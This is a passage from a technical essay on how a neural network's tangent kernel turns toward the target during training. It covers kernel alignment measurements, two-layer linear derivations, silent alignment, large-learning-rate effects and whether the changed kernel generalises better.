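Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues pointed out that earlier studies had used small batches of images, which reveal only a small part of the kernel's patterns. They used 10,000 training images from CIFAR-10, with the label +1 for the first five classes and −1 for the other five, and trained the small convolutional network LeNet on them. At each checkpoint they took the kernel's top 50 eigenvectors and computed how much of the labels lay along them:

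concentration = ‖Φₜy‖ ÷ ‖y‖

Here y is the list of labels and Φₜy contains the amount of y along each of the top 50 eigenvectors at checkpoint t. The result is 1 if these eigenvectors can reproduce the labels exactly. For labels unrelated to the kernel, it would be about 0.07, the square root of 50/10,000. The concentration grew strongly during training, which could not happen in a linearised network because its kernel is fixed.

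They then asked which other functions benefited from the kernel's movement, which matters more for claims that the network has become a better learner. They turned the 500th eigenfunction of a LeNet's initial kernel into labels of +1 and −1 and trained the network on them for 100 epochs (passes through the training data). Before and after training, they measured the kernel's alignment with each of the first 1,000 initial eigenfunctions. All the alignments rose because the gradients had become generally larger. But the alignment with the 500th eigenfunction rose far more than any other, and the rest hardly changed relative to one another. The researchers describe this as rotation in a single axis and report similar results for other networks and tasks.

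A simplified version of this change makes clear which tasks could benefit. Suppose that training on a target f, with labels of +1 and −1, adds exactly one pattern to the kernel:

K_new(x, x′) = K_old(x, x′) + c f(x) f(x′)

On n examples, the alignment with f increases by cn. For another target g with labels of +1 and −1, it increases by cnρ², where ρ is the average of f(x)g(x). If g agrees with f on 90% of the examples, ρ is 0.8 and the increase for g is 64% of the increase for f. If they agree on 75%, it is 25%, and if they agree on half, as two unrelated labellings would, it is zero.

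If g is the exact reverse of f, ρ is −1 and g gets the full benefit. This distinguishes a changed kernel from a stored answer. After retraining on reversed labels, the photograph model with a stored rule for animals output −2.96 for a cat outdoors instead of +1. If learning the rule had also raised the eigenvalue of the animal pattern from 0.1 to 40, the same retraining would have given an output of 0.2, which at least has the correct sign.

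The single-axis result therefore supports the claim that a network's bias moves toward its target function and counts against the idea that training on one task makes a network a better learner in general. A network that has learned to tell two groups of photographs apart should more easily relearn that distinction, or learn one that largely overlaps with it. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues expect the later kernel to be useful for fine-tuning on targets similar to the first.

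This evidence is limited in two ways. The 1,000 comparison functions were patterns from a random network, and none was a natural task related to the original one, such as sorting the same animals by species. Each network also learned only a single two-way label. Predicting the next word of a text requires many distinctions at once, so pretraining might change the kernel along many axes. That would be a much broader change in bias, but experiments with LeNet can't show whether it happens.

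### How long the kernel keeps moving

Researchers have reported both kernels that settle after a few epochs and kernels that move throughout training. If the kernel settled early, the rest of training would be lazy, and the network's bias would depend mainly on the data it was trained on first. A kernel that kept moving would give every later checkpoint a different bias.

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, measured how far the kernel had moved between two checkpoints of a ResNet20, a 20-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. For two kernel matrices K and K′ on the same examples, they defined

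kernel distance = 1 − Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼK′ᵢⱼ ÷ (‖K‖ × ‖K′‖)

The distance is 0 if one matrix is a multiple of the other, so uniform growth in the gradients doesn't count as movement. In the photograph model, raising the animal eigenvalue from 0.1 to 40 moves the kernel by a distance of about 0.75. Kernel velocity is the distance between the kernels at two nearby checkpoints, divided by the time between them. The checkpoints were 0.4 epochs apart in the experiments.

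The kernel's velocity was high at first, dropped within two or three epochs, and then stayed low but steady for the rest of the 200 epochs. Standard training lowers the learning rate in stages, which could itself slow the kernel down, so Fort and colleagues repeated the run with a constant learning rate and found the same two phases. They also copied the network at various epochs and trained the copies further on different random batches. Copies made in the first phase ended up in separate regions of low loss, with a barrier of higher loss on the straight line between them, while copies made later ended up in the same region. The kernel therefore slowed down at about the time when the choice of batches stopped affecting which region the network reached.

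Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, disputed the claim that training has a fast phase and a slow one. They trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in 64,000 realistic synthetic images. At many points during training, they extracted the kernel, fitted it to the full training set and recorded its error on test images. For the first 140 batches, about half an epoch, the kernel barely improved. It then improved at a constant rate until they stopped measuring at epoch 32, when the network's training error had dropped below 5%.

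Much of the disagreement comes from how the two groups measure a rate. Fort and colleagues measure change per epoch, while Vyas and colleagues plot error and time on logarithmic scales, where a constant rate means that the error falls by the same proportion each time training time doubles. If that proportion is 20%, the error falls by 20% from epoch 1 to epoch 2 and by 20% again from epoch 16 to epoch 32. Measured per epoch, the second fall is about 40 times slower, because it starts from a lower error and takes sixteen epochs instead of one. The same curve can therefore look like rapid change followed by very slow change. Vyas and colleagues accept that their results are compatible with the earlier ones.

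The two groups also measure different things. Kernel velocity includes every change in the kernel, whether or not it is useful for the task, while the error of an extracted kernel reflects only the useful changes. Given the later work, I doubt there is a sharp transition in usefulness, but neither study supports the stronger view that the kernel stops changing after a few epochs. Fort's kernels kept changing, and a kernel extracted from the network matched the accuracy of the full run only after 30 to 90 epochs of training.

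*Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracks the kernel of a vision transformer, a transformer that processes images, over 800 epochs. It describes the kernel's convergence as extremely rapid, which sounds like the early-settling view, but the kernel took between 50 and 200 epochs to settle, far longer than two or three. The measurement used only ten training examples, and small changes in a ten-by-ten matrix are easy to miss when the largest entries dominate it.

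Finer measurements suggest that the movement isn't smooth either. In *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025) trained several networks on about 2,000 images from two CIFAR-10 classes, using every image in every step. They measured a version of kernel alignment that, like CKA, ignores the kernel's overall size. With a large learning rate, the sharpness of the loss (its greatest curvature in any direction) rose and fell repeatedly. Alignment rose mostly while sharpness was falling. In a small vision transformer, alignment rose by 0.0100 between steps 130 and 145, fell by 0.0034 over the next 90 steps, and rose by 0.0065 in the 20 steps after that. Larger learning rates also led to higher final alignment, even though the networks were all trained to roughly the same loss.

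Each step in this experiment used all the images, so 130 steps are also 130 epochs. With batches of 100 from a set of 50,000 images, an epoch takes 500 steps. Statements such as "the kernel settles within three epochs" therefore don't carry over from one training method to another.

### Transformers and language models

Most measurements so far come from convolutional or fully connected networks. Jiang, Cohen and Li report that their findings in image networks, including the rise in the kernel's alignment with the labels, also hold in language transformers. This evidence is direct, but it comes only from supplementary experiments.

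Lin tracked the kernel of a one-layer transformer as it learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 29. Networks trained on this task often fit the training examples long before they can answer new ones, and then improve suddenly, which researchers call grokking. The trained network is known to use waves that depend on the sum of the two numbers, with only a few frequencies, which vary from run to run. Lin compared these waves with the five leading kernel patterns for the output layer's weights. The overlap grew smoothly through the transition, fastest near its start, and ended at 3.97 out of a possible 4, compared with 0.14 for random patterns. Since the correct answer depends only on the sum, these waves are parts of the target function, and the kernel had moved toward the parts that the network used.

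Lin's experiments also show why measuring the kernel only at the end of training isn't enough to tell whether it moved. In a simpler network on the same task, one group of leading patterns matched waves in the two separate inputs before any training, because of how the network and data were set up. Only a second group, which matched waves in the sum of the inputs, became aligned during training. In the language model Gemma-3-270M, Lin found kernel patterns that matched grammatical features, but she measured only the finished model. Training very probably produced most of that match, since a random network has no information about English grammar beyond what the input reveals.

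*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), where "alignment" refers to a model's behaviour and not to its kernel, assumes that the relative structure of the kernel stays roughly stable during short fine-tuning runs, and cites earlier experiments in support. Sun and Raskutti prove that the kernel of a pretrained transformer stays stable during fine-tuning if the network is wide enough. Neither paper rules out a rise in kernel alignment during fine-tuning. A kernel can turn slightly toward the labels and still be stable enough for an approximation, and a given model may not be wide enough for the proof to apply. How much the kernel moves in fine-tuning probably depends on the learning rate and the length of the run, as it does in image networks.

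For pretraining, the closest measurement is in the work of Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Reach*. They trained language models of several sizes, built like Meta's Llama 2, on a collection of simple stories. Computing the whole kernel would have been too expensive, so they derived a quantity that needs only the gradients of individual examples and less than doubles the cost of training:

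spectral position = Σₖ γₖ² pₖ

Here pₖ is pattern k's share of the sum of all eigenvalues, and γₖ² is the share of the current loss gradient that lies along that pattern. With squared error, the loss gradient is proportional to the network's current errors. A spectral position near 1 means the network is learning along its fastest pattern, and one near 0 means it is learning along slow ones. The spectral position fell throughout training, and fell further in larger models.

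The spectral position can fall even if the kernel never changes, so a fall doesn't show that the kernel is moving away from the target. Suppose the photograph model has to learn a target that lies half along the background pattern and half along the animal pattern. The spectral position starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.01 once the model has learned the background half, because only the animal half of the mistake remains. Kernel alignment compares the kernel with a fixed target, whereas the spectral position compares it with what the network still has to learn.

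Nikolaou and colleagues did find signs that the kernel was changing. In networks that could change their internal features, gradients grew as the spectral position fell, which kept learning going, while progress stalled in networks with frozen features. Larger gradients mean a larger kernel, but not necessarily one that is better aligned with the target. They did not track the kernel's alignment with a fixed target.

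In *The Global Empirical NTK*, Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) extended the kernel to cover all of a network's internal activity as well as its output. They showed that this kernel splits into two simpler parts, one of which depends only on the activity that the weights act on. They checked this formula on larger pretrained models, the Pythia language models with 70 million to 410 million weights. These tests used a snapshot of each model and did not compare kernels from different stages of training.

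The checkpoints needed to track the kernel through language-model pretraining already exist. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) follows Pythia models and the 7-billion-weight OLMo-2 through pretraining, which covered about 4 trillion tokens for OLMo-2, and finds three distinct phases in the geometry of their internal activity. Recording activity takes much less computation than recording gradients, but activity shows what a model currently computes, not which functions it would learn quickly next.

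A language model's kernel is hard to work with partly because it is so large. Gemma-3-270M has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, so its full kernel on Lin's 1,024 passages would have about 268 million rows, although methods such as hers avoid building it. It is also unclear which target to use, since next-word prediction has no single list of labels like the one for dogs and horses. One option is to pick a simple property, such as whether the next word is a noun, and track the kernel's alignment with it from random weights to the finished model. This would test whether pretraining moves the kernel toward one part of its task. Repeating the test for many properties would show whether the movement is as narrow as in LeNet.

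## Why gradient descent turns the kernel toward the target

The kernel turns toward the target because a network's layers multiply one another, so once one layer has learned a little about the target, the next layer learns faster in the same direction. A two-layer linear network is enough to show this and can be worked through by hand.

### A two-layer example

Let the network be f(x) = v · Wx, where x is a list of inputs, the matrix W turns them into hidden activity, and v holds the output weights. The gradient with respect to v is the hidden activity Wx. The gradient with respect to W is the table of all products of an output weight and an input. Adding the two contributions gives the tangent kernel:

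K(x, x′) = Wx · Wx′ + |v|² x · x′ = x′ᵀ(WᵀW + |v|² I)x

Here ᵀ swaps rows and columns and I is the identity matrix. Along any direction d of length 1 in the space of inputs, the kernel has strength |Wd|² + |v|². If the inputs vary equally in all directions, these strengths set how fast the network learns along each direction. The |v|² term is the same for every direction, so only W can make the strengths differ. When W is random, |Wd|² is the same on average for every direction, and the strengths start out roughly equal.

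Suppose the target is sβ · x, where β is a direction of length 1 and s is the strength of the signal. While the weights are small, the outputs are close to zero and the network's mistake is almost the whole target. The weights then change at the rates

dv/dt ≈ s Wβ and dW/dt ≈ s vβᵀ

with time measured as the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The second equation changes W only along β, so the network's response to every other direction keeps its small initial size. Along β, each layer drives the other. The sum v + Wβ grows as exp(st) and the difference v − Wβ shrinks as exp(−st), so v and Wβ soon become nearly equal. W is then close to vβᵀ, a matrix of rank one, which responds only to β. The kernel's strength is |v|² + |v|² along β and |v|² along every other direction, a ratio of 2 to 1. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, derive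 the same ratio for random initial weights.

Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and the target x₁. The hidden neurons start as 0.01x₁ and 0.01x₂, and the output weights as 0.01 and 0, so the kernel's strength starts at 0.0002 in both directions. At time 1.5, the kernel is 1.9 times as strong along x₁ as along x₂, but the output is only 0.2% of the target and the loss has fallen by less than half a percent. The output reaches half of the target at time 4.6, and the kernel's strength ends at about 2 along x₁ and 1 along x₂.

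### Depth makes the turn larger

In a linear network with L layers of weights, the ratio becomes L to 1. When the steps are very small, gradient descent keeps W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ constant for the first two layers, and likewise for each later pair of neighbouring layers. If the weights start small, these differences start near zero and stay there. The layers are then balanced, meaning each is close to rank one and all have the same size u. Once the first layer has turned to β, the output is u^L β · x.

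Each layer adds one term to the kernel. The first layer's weights act on the raw input, so they contribute u^(2L−2) x · x′, which treats all directions alike. Every later layer receives a signal that the first layer has already reduced to β · x, and contributes u^(2L−2)(β · x)(β · x′). The total is

K(x, x′) = u^(2L−2) [x · x′ + (L − 1)(β · x)(β · x′)]

All L layers contribute to the kernel along β, but only the first contributes along other directions. With L = 1, the kernel does not turn, which is why the photograph model had a fixed kernel.

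*A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training* (Shan and Bordelon, 2021) gives a ratio of L + 1 to 1 because its L counts the hidden layers but not the output layer. One formula in the appendix of Atanasov and colleagues' paper puts the factor L − 1 on the wrong term, but the sum over layers just above it gives the correct ratio, L to 1.

The formula predicts that deeper networks align more strongly, though never completely. If the inputs vary equally in 100 directions, the version of kernel alignment that ignores the kernel's overall size rises from 0.10 to 0.20 with two layers and to 0.45 with five. Shan and Bordelon tested the prediction by training networks of different depths on handwritten digits. The networks used ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. All the networks started with similar alignment, and the deeper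 ones ended with more.

### A kernel that changes to speed up training

A larger kernel speeds up learning even if it has not turned, so Shan and Bordelon first checked whether the kernel's size explained the speed of training. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 500 neurons to separate odd from even digits and compared it with two simulations that used its initial kernel throughout, one of which scaled that kernel up to the size of the trained network's final kernel. The real network still reduced its loss faster, so the kernel's change of shape must have helped.

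They then built a toy model in which the kernel changes in whatever way speeds up training. Let Δ be the list of mistakes on the training examples. Let Ψ be a matrix with one column of features per example, so that the kernel matrix is K = ΨᵀΨ. At each step, the mistakes shrink as the kernel dictates, while the features follow the gradient that would most reduce the loss after the next step. For very small steps,

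dΔ/dt = −ηKΔ and dΨ/dt = γηΨΔΔᵀ

where η is the learning rate and γ controls how fast the features change. Under these equations, K + γΔΔᵀ stays constant. The mistakes start as −y, because the outputs start at zero, and end at zero, so

K_final = K_initial + γyyᵀ

The kernel has gained only one pattern, the list of labels y. The simplified change used earlier to interpret the LeNet experiment has the same form, and so does the change in the deep linear network, with L − 1 in place of γ. If there is a single example with label 1, the initial kernel is 1 and γ = 3, the kernel grows to 3.25 by the time the mistake has halved and ends at 4.

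Unlike the toy model, ordinary gradient descent has no one-step lookahead, so the model can't prove that real networks behave this way. Shan and Bordelon compared the model with a Wide ResNet, a wider version of the ResNet image network, trained on 100 CIFAR-10 photographs. They chose γ to match the network's initial and final alignment. Between those points, the model's loss and alignment curves matched the network's only qualitatively.

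### Separate kernels for separate outputs

A network that sorts images into ten classes has ten outputs, each with its own gradients and therefore its own kernel. According to Shan and Bordelon, earlier studies had averaged these kernels, and an average cannot show whether the kernel of the "dog" output aligns with the dog class more than with the other nine. They measured each output's kernel separately and found that it aligned best with that output's target, an effect they call specialisation. They observed it in a two-layer ReLU network trained on ten digits and in a convolutional network trained on two classes of photographs.

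A four-layer linear network with ten outputs did not specialise. In a linear network, every output's kernel is a weighted sum of the same similarities, one for each layer's activity, and the weights depend on how strongly the output is connected to each layer. If the targets are of similar size, as Shan and Bordelon assume, these connections are about equally strong for all outputs, so the ten kernels are about the same.

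ReLU neurons remove this symmetry because each one learns only from the images that switch it on. Training strengthens the connections between the "dog" output and the neurons that dog images switch on. In Shan and Bordelon's approximation, cat images switch on about half of those neurons, so the part of the "dog" kernel that comes from first-layer weights grows about half as fast along the cat target as along the dog target. A simulation with ten well-separated clusters of points matched this prediction. The part that comes from the output weights, which all ten kernels share, grew at about the same rate along all ten targets.

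A change in bias can therefore be broader than it was in LeNet, which had only one output. A network with many outputs can gain along many axes, some of them shared, although all of them still belong to targets in its training data.

For a network with one output, Shan and Bordelon also analysed random labels of +1 and −1. With P training examples, they estimate that the part of the kernel due to the output weights initially grows about P/2 times as fast along the labels as along an average direction. So the mechanism works even for labels that follow no rule. Yet Baratin and colleagues found that, early in training on partly wrong labels, the kernel aligned better with the correct rule. The linear network may help explain why. Its first layer initially turns toward the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, and random label errors mostly cancel in that sum if there are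 many more examples than input dimensions. I suspect something similar happens in image networks, although neither study tested it.

### Turning before the loss falls

In the numerical example, the kernel had almost finished turning before the loss began to fall noticeably. Atanasov and colleagues call this silent alignment. The kernel turns while it is still tiny, then only grows in scale as the network fits the data. Silent alignment requires small initial weights and whitened data, meaning data transformed so that the inputs vary equally in all directions.

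In a two-layer ReLU network trained on 1,000 whitened images of handwritten zeros and ones, the kernel's alignment with the target levelled off at around time 50, but its size and the loss only began to change at around time 300. A Wide ResNet trained on 100 whitened photographs behaved similarly.

In a two-layer linear network, smaller initial weights separate the two stages further. The kernel turns in a time of about 1/s however small the weights are, but the time needed to fit the data grows with the logarithm of 1/σ, where σ is the scale of the initial weights. If the numerical example starts from 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the kernel still reaches a ratio of 1.9 at time 1.5, but the output does not reach half of the target until time 9.2. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) finds the same two timescales for high-dimensional data. With three or more layers, the two times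 grow at the same rate as the initial weights shrink, so the theory no longer guarantees that the kernel turns first, although it still turned first in the experiments of Atanasov and colleagues.

After silent alignment, the kernel only grows in scale, which speeds up training but otherwise has the same effect as a fixed kernel. The trained network is therefore close to kernel regression, the exact formula for fixed-kernel training, with the final kernel instead of the initial one. In the experiment with zeros and ones, kernel regression with the final kernel predicted the network's outputs on new images well, but regression with the initial kernel did not.

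In linear networks, however, turning the kernel makes the target faster to learn without changing which function the network learns from the whitened training data. When several linear functions fit those data, every kernel from initialization to the end of training gives the function with the smallest coefficients. The two-layer example therefore explains how training turns a kernel, but not how the turned kernel could give a better solution to the same task.

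### Why uneven data interfere

Real data are rarely whitened. For instance, neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, so photographs vary much more in some directions than in others. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, the early change in the two-layer network's W is proportional to vβᵀΣ, so the kernel first turns toward Σβ instead of β.

Suppose the target is x₁ + x₂, but the variance of x₁ is ten times that of x₂. The target direction lies at 45 degrees to the x₁ axis, while Σβ lies at about 6 degrees. At first the network learns almost entirely from x₁. To fit the data completely, it has to give both inputs the same weight, so W has to turn a second time, and it does so while the loss is falling. Different parts of the final function then form under kernels of different shapes, which breaks the equivalence with a single fixed kernel. (A linear network still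 ends at the kernel regression solution, but for the separate reason that all its kernels lead there.)

A similar problem arises when targets differ in strength. The kernel takes ten times as long to align with a target that has a tenth of the signal, and by then the network may already have fitted the stronger targets.

Atanasov and colleagues varied how much they whitened 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. With less whitening, the kernel of a two-layer ReLU network took longer to align and kept changing while the loss fell. The final kernel also predicted the network's outputs less accurately, though still much better than the initial kernel did. This fits Vyas and colleagues' finding that the kernel keeps improving long after training starts, since they did not start from whitened data and tiny weights. Silent alignment is best seen as an idealized special case. In ordinary training, the kernel probably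 turns toward the target while the network is fitting the data.

### Jumps at large learning rates

The derivations so far assume very small steps. Large steps add another source of alignment. In the 2025 experiments by Jiang and colleagues described earlier, alignment rose mostly while the sharpness of the loss was falling. In a four-layer fully connected network, for example, alignment rose by 0.0287 in six steps of falling sharpness, then fell by 0.0210 over the next 15 steps as sharpness rose. In VGG-11, a convolutional network, alignment rose by 0.10 in three steps.

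These cycles occur because gradient descent becomes unstable when the sharpness exceeds 2/η. On a bowl-shaped loss with curvature h, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh. If h is above 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots by more than the last. In practice, sharpness often climbs to this threshold and then hovers around it, which researchers call the edge of stability.

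Jiang and colleagues explain the jumps with the two-layer linear network. After its early alignment, the kernel matrix on the training examples is roughly

K ≈ c² XᵀX + m² ŷŷᵀ

where X holds the inputs, ŷ is the list of labels scaled to length 1, c is the size of the output weights, and m is the size of the first layer's response to the training examples. The first term favours the directions in which the inputs vary most, and the second favours the target. Sharpness is roughly proportional to c².

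When sharpness is above the threshold of 2/η, the outputs swing back and forth along the inputs' main direction, by a larger amount each time. Eventually the swings are so large that gradient descent reduces the output weights, and c² falls. The first layer's update has two effects on m²: one proportional to η, which shrinks it, and one proportional to η², which enlarges it. Along the direction of the swings, the second effect is larger exactly when sharpness is above the threshold. So m² grows while c² falls, and the target's share of the kernel increases. Once sharpness drops below the threshold, the swings die down and a new cycle can begin. Over many cycles, c² hovers around the same level, but m² tends to keep growing.

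This analysis assumes, among other simplifications, that one direction dominates the inputs and that the target is spread evenly over all of them. An experiment on nonlinear networks gives more direct evidence. Jiang and colleagues approximated the average path of training, with the swings smoothed out, by taking very small steps on the loss plus a penalty on sharpness. This reproduced the higher alignment seen at larger learning rates. When they removed the penalty partway through, alignment fell below the level reached with it. Falling sharpness therefore seems to cause the extra alignment.

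Larger learning rates also led to higher alignment when Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-small, a small pretrained language model, on 1,024 film reviews, and when they trained the fully connected network on random batches instead of all its data at once. Sharpness has no clear cycles with random batches, so they could not link the increase in alignment to particular periods of falling sharpness.

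### When the kernel does not turn

The kernel turns only if training changes the weights enough to change the gradients. Whether this happens depends on the training regime, so the same architecture's inductive bias can change in one regime and stay nearly fixed in another.

Large initial weights can prevent the kernel from turning toward the target, for the same reason that they kept it nearly constant in the earlier two-weight example. If the hidden neurons in the two-input example start as 10x₁ and 10x₂, with both output weights at zero, training changes the kernel's strength from 100 in both directions to 100.02 along x₁ and 100.01 along x₂. The network has learned the target perfectly, but its kernel is still almost equally strong in both directions.

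Jacot and colleagues proved that very wide networks in the standard kernel scaling also keep a fixed kernel. At finite width, a different output scale can let the kernel change. Shan and Bordelon divided the output of their Wide ResNet by a factor γ and multiplied the learning rate by γ², which leaves the initial speed of learning unchanged but makes the features change faster. At γ = 1, the network was wide enough that its kernel hardly changed. With the same architecture and the same 100 photographs, larger values of γ made the kernel align with the target sooner and more strongly, and the loss fell faster.

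Very small steps do not keep the kernel from turning, although they are often mentioned alongside these conditions. The kernel turns even in the theory of silent alignment, which assumes infinitely small steps. Small steps do remove the jumps, because the network can finish fitting the data before its sharpness reaches 2/η. They are probably associated with fixed kernels because of the proofs about very wide networks. *Analyzing Sharpness along GD Trajectory* (2022) points out that convergence proofs of this kind require very small learning rates and do not cover the larger ones common in practice. Small steps can also make a kernel look fixed if training stops too soon. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the kernel in the first numerical example would need about 15,000 steps to reach a ratio of 1.9.

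## Does the changed kernel generalise better or only fit faster?

On ordinary image tasks, a kernel that has changed during training usually generalises better than the initial kernel and fits the training labels faster. However, on at least one artificial task, the changed kernel fitted the labels faster but did much worse on new images.

### Freezing the kernel at a checkpoint

Fort and colleagues compared kernels from different stages of training by freezing them. They first trained a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 in the usual way until it reached some checkpoint, with weights w*. They then replaced the network with its linearised version at that checkpoint,

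f_lin(x) = f(x; w*) + ∇f(x; w*) · (w − w*)

and trained only this version for another 200 epochs. Here f(x; w*) is the network's output at the checkpoint, and the kernel keeps its checkpoint values throughout.

Linearising the network after three or four epochs, instead of at its random initial weights, cut test error at least threefold. Linearising after 30 to 90 epochs, or 15% to 45% of the full run, gave about the same error as ordinary training for all 200 epochs. Fort and colleagues used the test labels to stop each linearised run where its test error was lowest, which makes the match with the full network look slightly better than it is. This matters less for the threefold improvement, because the runs with the initial kernel were stopped the same way.

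A bigger problem is that the linearised network includes the term f(x; w*), so it starts with the predictions of a network that has trained for four epochs and already classifies many images correctly. The threefold improvement therefore combines the effect of these predictions with that of a better kernel, and the experiment cannot separate them.

In *Properties of the After Kernel* (2021), Philip Long tested the kernel alone, without the network's stored answers. He took the tangent kernel from trained networks, which he called the after-kernel, and used it in a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. The after-kernel did much better than the initial kernel, both for fully connected networks on handwritten digits and for a small convolutional network on photographs of cats and dogs. For much of training, the classifier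 built on the network's current kernel also had a much lower test error than the network. The kernel evidently contained more than the network's current answers, although the comparison favours the classifier, which had finished fitting the labels when the network had not.

To check whether the kernel's later movement depends on the learning rate, Fort and colleagues also continued ordinary training from each checkpoint at a rate of 0.001, a hundredth of the usual rate. For checkpoints from the first few epochs, this gave a lower error than linearised training. For later checkpoints the two did about equally well, so letting the kernel change at that low rate made little difference to the error. But ordinary training at the usual rate beat linearised training from any checkpoint before epoch 30 to 90. After the first few epochs, the useful changes in the kernel therefore seem to come mainly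 from large steps. This fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that larger learning rates lead to higher kernel alignment.

### A kernel that fits faster but generalises worse

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found the opposite on a different target. They used the 400th eigenfunction of a ResNet-18's initial kernel to label CIFAR-10 images +1 or −1, then trained three models on those labels: the ResNet-18 itself, its linearised version at random weights, and a linear model that used the ResNet-18's kernel after 100 epochs of training on the same labels. This last model left out the trained network's output, so it did not start from that network's predictions.

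The linear model with the trained kernel reduced its training loss much faster than the one with the initial kernel. Since the two models differed in their kernels, the change in the kernel must account for the extra speed. But the model with the trained kernel also had much lower test accuracy, about as low as the network's. Kernels taken after only a few epochs already did worse than the initial one.

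When the real categories from the LeNet experiment were used instead, the kernel's change greatly improved test accuracy for some networks. Ordinary networks outperformed their linearised versions mostly on larger training sets. With few examples, a network can fit the labels without moving its weights far, so its kernel tends to change less.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues derived the target from the initial kernel, as in their other eigenfunction tasks, and computed it from all 60,000 images, including the test images. A natural task would rarely suit the initial kernel so well. The experiment shows that a kernel can align more closely with its training labels and become worse, but it tells us little about how often this happens in practice.

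### How one mechanism produces both results

A short calculation shows how the same kind of change can help on one task and harm on another. Let h be the function that the network has learned, with values of +1 and −1. It matches the labels on every training example but may be wrong elsewhere. Suppose that training adds the single pattern c h(x) h(x′) to the old kernel, K_old, as in the simplified version of the LeNet experiment. Kernel regression with the new kernel on the same training examples then gives

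f_new(x) = [f_old(x) + cN h(x)] ÷ (1 + cN)

where f_old is the result of kernel regression with the old kernel, and N is the squared kernel norm of the training labels under the old kernel. The new prediction is a weighted average of the old prediction and h. If cN is 9, for example, h has 90% of the weight and decides almost every answer.

Suppose the old kernel classifies 70% of new images correctly and h classifies 90% correctly. Changing the kernel then raises accuracy to about 90%. If the old kernel classifies 75% correctly and h only 60%, the same change lowers accuracy to about 60%. The model fits the training labels faster in both cases, because h is always right on the training examples and the new kernel is therefore better aligned with their labels. This speedup doesn't depend on how h classifies the new images, but the accuracy does.

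Real kernels change in more complicated ways, but the formula is consistent with the finding that the harmful kernel was about as accurate as the network that produced it. It also predicts that h matters most when the target is hard for the old kernel, because N is then large. Whether the changed kernel helps on such a task depends on whether the network has learned a rule or only a way to reproduce its training labels.

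### What a better scaling exponent means

A comparison at one size of training set can be misleading, because more data may reverse the ranking. Vyas and colleagues therefore measured how quickly test error falls as the training set grows. They used their convolutional network for telling dogs from horses, the tangent kernel of that network at random weights, and the kernel of an infinitely wide version of it. All three used the same optimiser and settings. The researchers fitted each set of results with

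error = A × (1/n + α)^β

where n is the number of training examples and α allows the error to level off at some minimum. The scaling exponent, β, was 0.307 for the network, 0.213 for the infinite-width kernel and 0.185 for the initial kernel of the actual network.

If we ignore α and assume that all three learners misclassify 20% of new images after training on 1,000 examples, then with a million examples the network's error would be 2.4%, compared with 4.6% for the infinite-width kernel and 5.6% for the initial kernel. The initial kernel would need about 95 million examples to reach 2.4%. A larger β means that the relative advantage keeps growing as data are added, whereas a smaller A with the same β reduces error by a fixed proportion, such as half, at every training set size.

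The network's measured error fell from 15.0% with 500 examples to 4.1% with 64,000, about a 3.7-fold reduction. An exponent of 0.307 without α would give a 4.4-fold reduction. Vyas and colleagues found a similar ordering when the task was to classify digits from photographed house numbers as odd or even, with exponents of 0.28 for the network, 0.22 for the infinite-width kernel and 0.19 for the initial kernel.

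A network differs from its initial kernel in more than one way, so these exponents alone don't prove that the kernel's movement is responsible. Changing the width gives a more direct test, because very wide networks have nearly fixed kernels. With 4,000 training examples, widening the dog-and-horse network at first reduced its error, but further widening raised the error toward that of the infinite-width kernel. The same pattern was stronger with the house numbers, where the researchers could train much wider networks. This is the result one would expect if a moving kernel helps on these tasks.

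The benefit also depends on the learning rate. Reducing it by a factor of 1,000 lowered the network's exponent from 0.307 to 0.204, slightly below that of the infinite-width kernel. But on a small artificial task, the network still outperformed both kernels at learning rates so low that reducing them further made no difference. Large steps seem to account for much of the benefit in the photograph experiment, but a network can benefit from a changing kernel without them.

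### The after-kernel test with 500 examples

Vyas and colleagues also tested whether a kernel keeps improving as its network is trained on more data. They trained separate copies of the dog-and-horse network on between 1,000 and 1,024,000 examples and extracted each network's kernel at the point in training where the network's test error was lowest. They then fitted each kernel to only 500 labelled examples, without using the network's output. The error on new images kept falling as the network's training set grew, up to 1,024,000 examples.

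According to the paper's main text, the 500 examples were a subset of those that had already trained the network, but according to the caption of the results figure, they were fresh. Reused examples would be easier to fit, since the network might have memorised those images. The difference is probably small here. In a related comparison, Vyas and colleagues fitted each kernel to as many examples as its network had trained on, and reused and fresh examples gave very similar results. Also, if the 500 examples were reused, they would be only about 0.05% of the training set in the largest run.

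But even fresh images of dogs and horses belong to a task that the network has already learned. With a strongly changed kernel, very few labels are needed to recover what it learned. Take the simplified kernel again, with c equal to 99 and K_old(x₁, x₁) equal to 1, and fit it to a single image x₁ with label y₁. The prediction for another image x is

f(x) = y₁ × [K_old(x, x₁) + 99 h(x) h(x₁)] ÷ 100

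which is almost entirely h or its reverse. The one label only settles which animal to call +1. If the network had learned h from a million labelled images, this model would be nearly as accurate as the network after seeing one.

This is a change in inductive bias by the definition used here, because the model starts by outputting zero for every image and easily learns to distinguish dogs from horses whichever animal has the label +1. But the bias consists largely of knowledge about dogs and horses, acquired from up to a million labels. The test therefore shows that earlier training helps a learner get more from 500 further labels on the same task. It doesn't show that the learner would do better on a different task, and the finding that LeNet's kernel turned mainly toward one function gives some reason to doubt that it would.

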